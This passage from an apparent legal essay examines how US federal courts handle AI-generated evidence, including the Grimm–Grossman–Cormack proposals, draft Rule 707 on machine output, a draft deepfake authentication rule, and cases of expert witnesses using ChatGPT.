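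In the first, one company sues another for breach of contract and asks for all relevant documents. The other company has terabytes of files, so it uses technology-assisted review to find the relevant ones. The first company complains that the software has missed some. The judge considers how much money is at stake, what the search has already cost and how much a further search would probably find, and may decide that the result is good enough. Missing a few documents is not disastrous unless it severely damages the first company's case.

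In the second, a judge is sentencing a man for possessing drugs with intent to distribute. He has two earlier drug convictions and a history of mental illness and substance abuse. A system similar to COMPAS gives him a 70 percent chance of reoffending within two years of release, unless his sentence includes treatment for both problems. The prosecutor cites the 70 percent and asks for a long prison term. The defence objects that the system is meant for choosing services for offenders, that its data are national, that nobody has independently validated it, and that the developer's secrecy prevents the defence from testing it. A simpler objection is that the prosecutor left out a condition. The prediction applies only if he goes without treatment, which makes it an argument for treatment.

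The contrast vividly illustrates the paper's point about harm, but neither judge is deciding whether to admit evidence at a trial. The first dispute is about discovery, when parties exchange documents. The rules of civil procedure govern it, and nobody is offering the software's sorting as proof of anything. In the second, Grimm and colleagues say the judge should exclude the prediction under Rule 403 if the risk to the defendant substantially outweighs its value. Yet they note in a footnote on *Loomis* that the evidence rules do not apply at sentencing. The judge could still give the prediction no weight, for all the reasons the defence lists, but would not be applying Rule 403.

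No federal rule of evidence raises the standard of proof for admission when the stakes are higher. A proponent who must prove that an expert's method is reliable has to show that it is more likely than not reliable, whether the case is a murder trial or a contract dispute. The law deals with the difference in stakes mainly at the verdict, by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal cases. Rule 403 covers unfair prejudice and confusion, not the severity of the penalty, but it gives some support for considering the stakes when admitting evidence at a trial. Misleading a jury is worse when the verdict could send someone to prison, and a judge may reasonably take that into account.

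High stakes also make it worse to exclude good evidence. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let p be the chance that an AI result is correct, h the harm of admitting it if it is wrong, and g the harm of excluding it if it is right. The expected harm of admitting it is (1 − p) × h, and the expected harm of excluding it is p × g. Admission does less harm when:

p > h/(h + g)

If h and g are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. Doubling both leaves it there, so higher stakes alone do not justify stronger proof. The threshold depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If a prosecutor offers the result, and wrongly admitting it would be ten times as bad as wrongly excluding it, the threshold rises to 91 percent. If a defendant offers it and the harms are reversed, the threshold falls to 9 percent. The model is crude, since jurors may discount weak evidence and few verdicts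 depend on one item. But it suggests that the paper's principle works best for evidence against a criminal defendant, and that judges should hesitate to apply it to evidence in a defendant's favour.

*Puloka* was a case of the second kind, with a life sentence at stake, but excluding the enhanced video probably did the defence little harm. The jury could watch the original, and according to Casebriefs, another defence expert could base his testimony on it.

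### Settling the matter before trial

All this takes time, and Grimm and colleagues warn against attempting it in the middle of a trial. No federal procedural rule specifically required parties to disclose AI evidence when they wrote. Parties must disclose what their experts will say, but these disclosures are often vaguer than the rules demand, so the other side may not realise that AI is involved. They recommend the following timetable:

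1. Well before trial, the lawyers discuss whether either side will offer AI evidence, and what information about the system the other side will receive.
2. The judge asks the same question while scheduling the case, and sets one deadline for producing the evidence and another for challenging it.
3. The judge rules on any claim that the information is a trade secret.
4. The judge holds a hearing, with witnesses if necessary, early enough to leave time for a considered decision.

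If the parties' experts leave the judge unable to decide, Rule 706 allows the court to appoint its own. This could be particularly useful when one side cannot afford an expert who understands the system.

An expert witness's use of AI came out late in a Texas lawsuit over a 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory. The explosion killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. The plaintiffs alleged that the manufacturer 3M had failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly, and 3M hired an engineer as an expert witness. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, reported from court records that the engineer had used ChatGPT to write significant portions of his report. In one prompt, he asked it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault".

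The plaintiffs' lawyers discovered the engineer's use of AI through a five-page document that looked AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that his deposition, his questioning under oath before trial, stopped for three hours while he collected his chat logs. The logs ran to about 350 pages. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80 percent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

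An error rate for ChatGPT would help little here. The prompt specified the conclusion, so ChatGPT could have given the same answer whatever had caused the explosion. Under Rule 702 or a similar state rule, the judge would need to know whether the engineer had reached his opinion by a sound method before asking ChatGPT to help present it. The chat logs are the best evidence of that, which is a good reason to require experts to hand over their prompts with their reports.

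In a federal case in New York, the plaintiff's expert was allowed to testify after consulting ChatGPT because he had already finished his report. His opinion was that an axe's head should have been attached in another way, and when he asked ChatGPT about the best way to attach it, its answer agreed with his. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* reports that the court held a *Daubert* hearing and found "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired his judgment. The ruling seems right, though ChatGPT's agreement should not have made his opinion any more persuasive.

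The timetable has no effect on AI output that nobody offers in court. Resch describes how police might use AI enhancement to make a blurred number plate readable, trace the car and build the case on what they find in it. The prosecutor can offer the car and its contents without mentioning the software. Defence lawyers would have to discover its use themselves, by asking which programs the police ran on the footage, and then challenge the search under constitutional law.

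## Whether the existing rules are enough

Grimm, Grossman and Cormack worked with the rules as they stood in 2021 because amending a federal rule takes years and AI changes much faster. A rule written for one kind of system could be out of date before it took effect. Flexible rules can cover systems that nobody has built yet.

Grimm, Grossman and Cormack were right about the delay in changing the rules. In May 2026 the federal rule-makers discussed a draft rule on deepfakes, which are audio, images or video fabricated or altered with AI and presented as genuine. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, said that even if they published the draft that summer, it could not take effect before December 2028. They did not publish it. On the same timetable, a draft published in August 2027 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, eight years after the article.

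The rules are slow to amend, which is a reason to keep them general, but a new rule can be general too. One that merely extended Rule 702 to AI output would become outdated no faster than Rule 702 itself. Relying on the existing rules' flexibility also lets judges treat the same evidence differently. A judge who accepts the article's reading of Rule 102 will require a proponent to prove that a face-matching system works, while another who reads Rule 901 literally may send the same match to the jury.

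### What Grimm and Grossman proposed later

Grimm and Grossman themselves later proposed amendments to the rules. Their proposals, which the Committee considered in 2024, distinguish acknowledged AI evidence, which both sides agree an AI system produced, from suspected deepfakes.

For acknowledged AI evidence, Grimm and Grossman wanted to rewrite Rule 901(b)(9) to require the proponent to show a "valid and reliable" result instead of an "accurate" one. The proponent would also have to describe the training data and the software, and show that they had worked properly in the case at hand. The proposal is nearly the same in substance as the article's 2021 advice, but the two evidently no longer wanted to rely on judges to read that advice into the existing text.

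Grimm and Grossman went further on deepfakes. NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025) quotes their proposed rule, under which the challenger must first show that a jury "reasonably could find" that AI had altered or fabricated the item. The item is then admissible only if its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger. If a judge finds the two about equal, Rule 403 requires admitting the evidence, while the proposal would require excluding it. No flexible reading of Rule 403 gives that result, so on this point they revised their view that the existing rules were adequate, though they had acknowledged in 2021 that more specific rules might come.

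### The gap in Rule 702

The Committee began studying AI in 2023 and found that Rule 702 does not clearly apply when the proponent presents AI output with a Rule 902(13) certificate, or through a lay witness who, in the Committee's words, merely "pressed the button". Grimm and colleagues had tried to close the same gap by borrowing the Daubert factors.

The Committee thought closing the gap might take a new rule. It did not want to amend Rule 702 again so soon after the 2023 changes, or to add a passage about machines to a rule that covers every kind of expert.

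The Department of Justice takes a position closer to the article's. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the Committee that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. Her argument has the same weakness as the one from Rule 102. A judge may use the power, but the rule doesn't require it or set a standard for how good the system has to be.

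### Proposed Rule 707

In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended publishing a new Rule 707, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025). Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's conditions if the same conclusion would be subject to that rule coming from a witness. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

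The draft went out for public comment in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments, according to its agenda book (2026). Of the 59 that arrived by the February deadline, 3 supported the rule as drafted, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association wanted a rule now because they believed parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the Committee that defenders were seeing this too. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert. But if someone feeds the copy into an AI tool that infers who is working with whom, the tool is doing an analyst's job, and she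 thought it should have to meet the same test as an analyst.

Opponents doubted that the problem exists. One witness wrote that a search of the case law in January 2026 had found no attempt to offer the conclusions of generative AI without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). Shapiro also called the problem anticipatory. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because the witness searched only for generative AI, which doesn't include face matches. The search was also limited to reported decisions, and many rulings on evidence never appear in a published opinion. The defenders' experience is better evidence that the problem already exists, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

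Most commenters thought "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, pointed out that the term literally covers a computer printout (WLF 2026). But the draft applied only to output that would need an expert if a person gave it in evidence, and a phone bill, for example, would not. The objection still has some force, because lawyers would have spent time arguing about which printouts qualified. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the Committee, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

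In a more serious objection, WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) predicts that the rule would let in more unreliable AI evidence, though it praises the aim of keeping such evidence from juries. Several commenters feared that parties would use a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert to avoid calling experts. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". She is right about the law, since the draft added a condition and removed none. But the critics' prediction could still come true if judges who now insist on an expert took the rule as permission to stop.

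### How much of an expert?

Some commenters wanted to rule out that possibility by requiring an expert every time. The best argument for this is that an expert can be cross-examined. A validation study can show that a system is wrong 2 percent of the time, but a lawyer can ask an expert whether the dim photograph in this case resembles the ones in the test. Others replied that good independent tests can prove that a system works, and that an absolute requirement would look outdated if future systems could demonstrate their own accuracy.

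Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the Committee, prepared three versions:

| Version | Expert needed to persuade the judge | Expert needed in front of the jury |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always | No |
| Two | Ordinarily | No |
| Three | Always | Yes |

Version Three would make Rule 707 largely redundant, because every case would involve an expert and so fall under Rule 702. The members preferred Version Two, which lets the judge rely on other proof "in exceptional circumstances", such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

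Version Two also has a gap, because an expert could satisfy the judge before trial, perhaps only in an affidavit, and the jury could then see the output with no expert at trial to question. The draft note to the rule acknowledges that this "is a concern" and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. A warning seems a weak substitute for a witness, particularly when the output is used against a criminal defendant who cannot afford an expert to challenge it.

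The redraft also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines, following a 2020 statute, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition is still broad enough to include a thermostat, so the condition about expert testimony remains the main limit on the rule's scope. The redraft replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as a distance on Google Maps. Shapiro thought this exemption too subjective to protect established technologies. Roth expected some uncertainty until courts settled which technologies qualify.

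The proponent would also have to give the other side reasonable notice, which would put part of the article's pre-trial timetable into a rule. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not learn until trial that they need such evidence.

The draft note covers many of the article's concerns, including function creep, bias, unrepresentative training data, and whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system in similar conditions. These concerns are common in the field, so the Committee did not necessarily take them from the article. The note also has a clear position on opaque systems, on which the article is inconsistent. Under the note, a proponent who cannot explain a system should usually fail to get its output admitted, but may succeed if an expert describes how the developer trained it and shows from validation studies that it is rarely wrong.

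On 7 May 2026 the Committee decided not to recommend Rule 707 for the time being. The changes were large enough to need a second round of public comment, and members wanted to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers first. They postponed the question to a small conference at their autumn meeting.

### Authentication and accuracy

The Committee's work also bears on the article's use of Rule 901(b)(9), which requires proof that a process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* explains that the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried wants to abolish the rule on the ground that it confuses authentication with legal reliability. A printout from a faulty breath-testing machine is authentic if it came from that machine, even though the result is wrong.

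The confusion matters because it puts accuracy under the lighter standard for authentication. Grimm, Grossman and Cormack keep accuracy as part of authentication and try to raise the standard, while Imwinkelried would remove accuracy from authentication altogether.

The Committee prefers to leave Rule 901(b)(9) in place for devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines, and not to rely on it for AI. Its draft note says that output satisfying Rule 707 would automatically satisfy Rule 901(b)(9), but not the reverse. This is tidier than the article's method because a judge would not have to treat a question about accuracy as one about origin. But Rule 707 has not been adopted. Until it is, a lawyer opposing a face match offered without an expert still needs the article's argument or Rule 403.

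### Why not hearsay?

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies, because the jury cannot watch the speaker answer questions under oath. A face match looks similar because it is a claim about who is in an image, and nobody can question the software that produced it.

Grimm and colleagues reject the comparison with hearsay. The hearsay rule concerns statements by people, and a program's output has no human speaker who could take an oath or whose demeanour a jury could observe. The Committee reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

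Roth had accepted in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that the hearsay rule fits machines badly, but she thought lawyers took too much comfort from that. A machine can mislead a jury because of its design, its data or a careless operator, and jurors have no better means of noticing this than of noticing a human witness's lies, faulty memory or poor perception. She argued that the other side should therefore get ways to attack a machine's credibility, including access to the machine before trial and to its earlier outputs.

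Questions about validity and reliability mostly help the judge decide whether to admit the output. Roth is also concerned with what the jury hears afterwards, which the article's approach leaves out. The draft note to Rule 707 partly addresses her concern by suggesting that an opponent might attack AI output by pointing to its inconsistencies, much as Rule 806 lets a party attack the credibility of an absent speaker. The three different answers that Copilot gave Judge Schopf in *Weber* are the kind of inconsistency an opponent could use.

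The hearsay rule still applies to people's statements that appear in AI output. If a bank employee leaves a voicemail saying that a customer missed a payment, and the bank offers a software transcript to prove the missed payment, the employee's statement raises the usual hearsay question. The transcript also raises the question of whether the software transcribed the words accurately.

### Deepfakes

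Everything so far assumes that both sides know an AI system produced the evidence. The article says little about cases where they disagree, and its main advice does not help with them. Suppose a prosecutor offers a video of a robbery and says a phone recorded it, but the defendant says someone made it with AI. On the prosecutor's account, there is no AI system to test, and the defendant may not know which program made the video. Even the program's accuracy figures would not settle the dispute, because a better program makes more convincing fakes.

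A party could offer the result of a deepfake detector, but that result is itself acknowledged AI evidence and raises all the earlier questions about testing. A positive result is also weak evidence when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. If 1 recording in 100 is fake, only about 16 percent of those it flags are fake. If other evidence has already made a fake as likely as not, the figure is 95 percent. A judge therefore needs some independent reason for suspicion before giving a positive result much weight.

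Better detectors may not arrive. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Brinsa (2026) reports on a panel that opened the Committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic material. Brinsa sensibly treats Anderson's view as a prediction, not a proof, but her work on labelling AI content gives it some weight.

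The Committee's draft Rule 901(c) therefore concentrates on who has to prove what:

1. The challenger must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough.
2. The proponent must then persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

Under the current rules, a judge who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the robbery video is genuine can let the jury see it, as with the disputed letter. Under the draft, the judge would exclude the video once the challenger had met the first requirement. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in it would not usually be enough to prevent this, because a good fake would also show recognisable people. If the judge admits the video, the challenger can still tell the jury that it is fake.

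The Committee's draft sets a better test than the one Grimm and Grossman proposed, because it has the judge estimate directly how likely a video is to be genuine. Under their test, the judge would weigh the video's value as proof against its prejudicial effect, but a fake video proves nothing, so the judge would have to make that estimate first.

Members disagreed about the first step. Shapiro asked how anyone could produce evidence of an undetectable fake. Furman had the opposite worry, that a defendant might only have to swear he was not the person in the video. Furman seems right about sworn statements from people who were there, since a jury could believe them. This would lead to more hearings, but a prosecutor with the original phone and a clear record of who had handled it should usually win them.

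Capra has suggested eight kinds of evidence that a challenger could use, including odd timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held it, and the proponent's known use of AI tools. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern what a person could see or hear in the recording. Most challenges would therefore depend on the file's history, which the other side will often have. A right to inspect the original file and device may matter as much as the standard of proof.

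The main objection to the draft is that courts can already handle deepfakes under the existing rules. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued this in 2020 and still does, according to Starling Lab (2026). One Committee member similarly said that judges have dealt with forged documents for generations, and added that offering fake evidence is a crime. Furman replied that deepfakes are easier to make, harder to detect and more powerful in front of a jury.

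The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial judges in January 2026, and only 15 of the 931 who replied had seen evidence challenged as a deepfake. A narrow majority of the others nevertheless wanted the rules amended. Fakes that nobody questioned would not appear in these figures. One judge described a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings had led to another person's indictment, though nobody has established that AI produced them. The fabrication became public when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice.

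Two rulings that Capra described to the Committee suggest that the present rules can be too strict or too lenient. A New York appeal court excluded a video as a deepfake, and the dissenting judge complained that proponents would now have to prove that every item of evidence was not a deepfake. A federal court in Virginia let a witness authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. Capra thought the draft would change both results. The rulings weaken the claim that ordinary authentication is enough, though two cases from different court systems are not much evidence.

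In 2025 the Committee chose to keep the draft in reserve in case a problem appeared, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. It was still an unapproved working draft when Brinsa wrote on 20 October 2026. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid concern about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. The parent committee, which must approve any draft before publication, meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.
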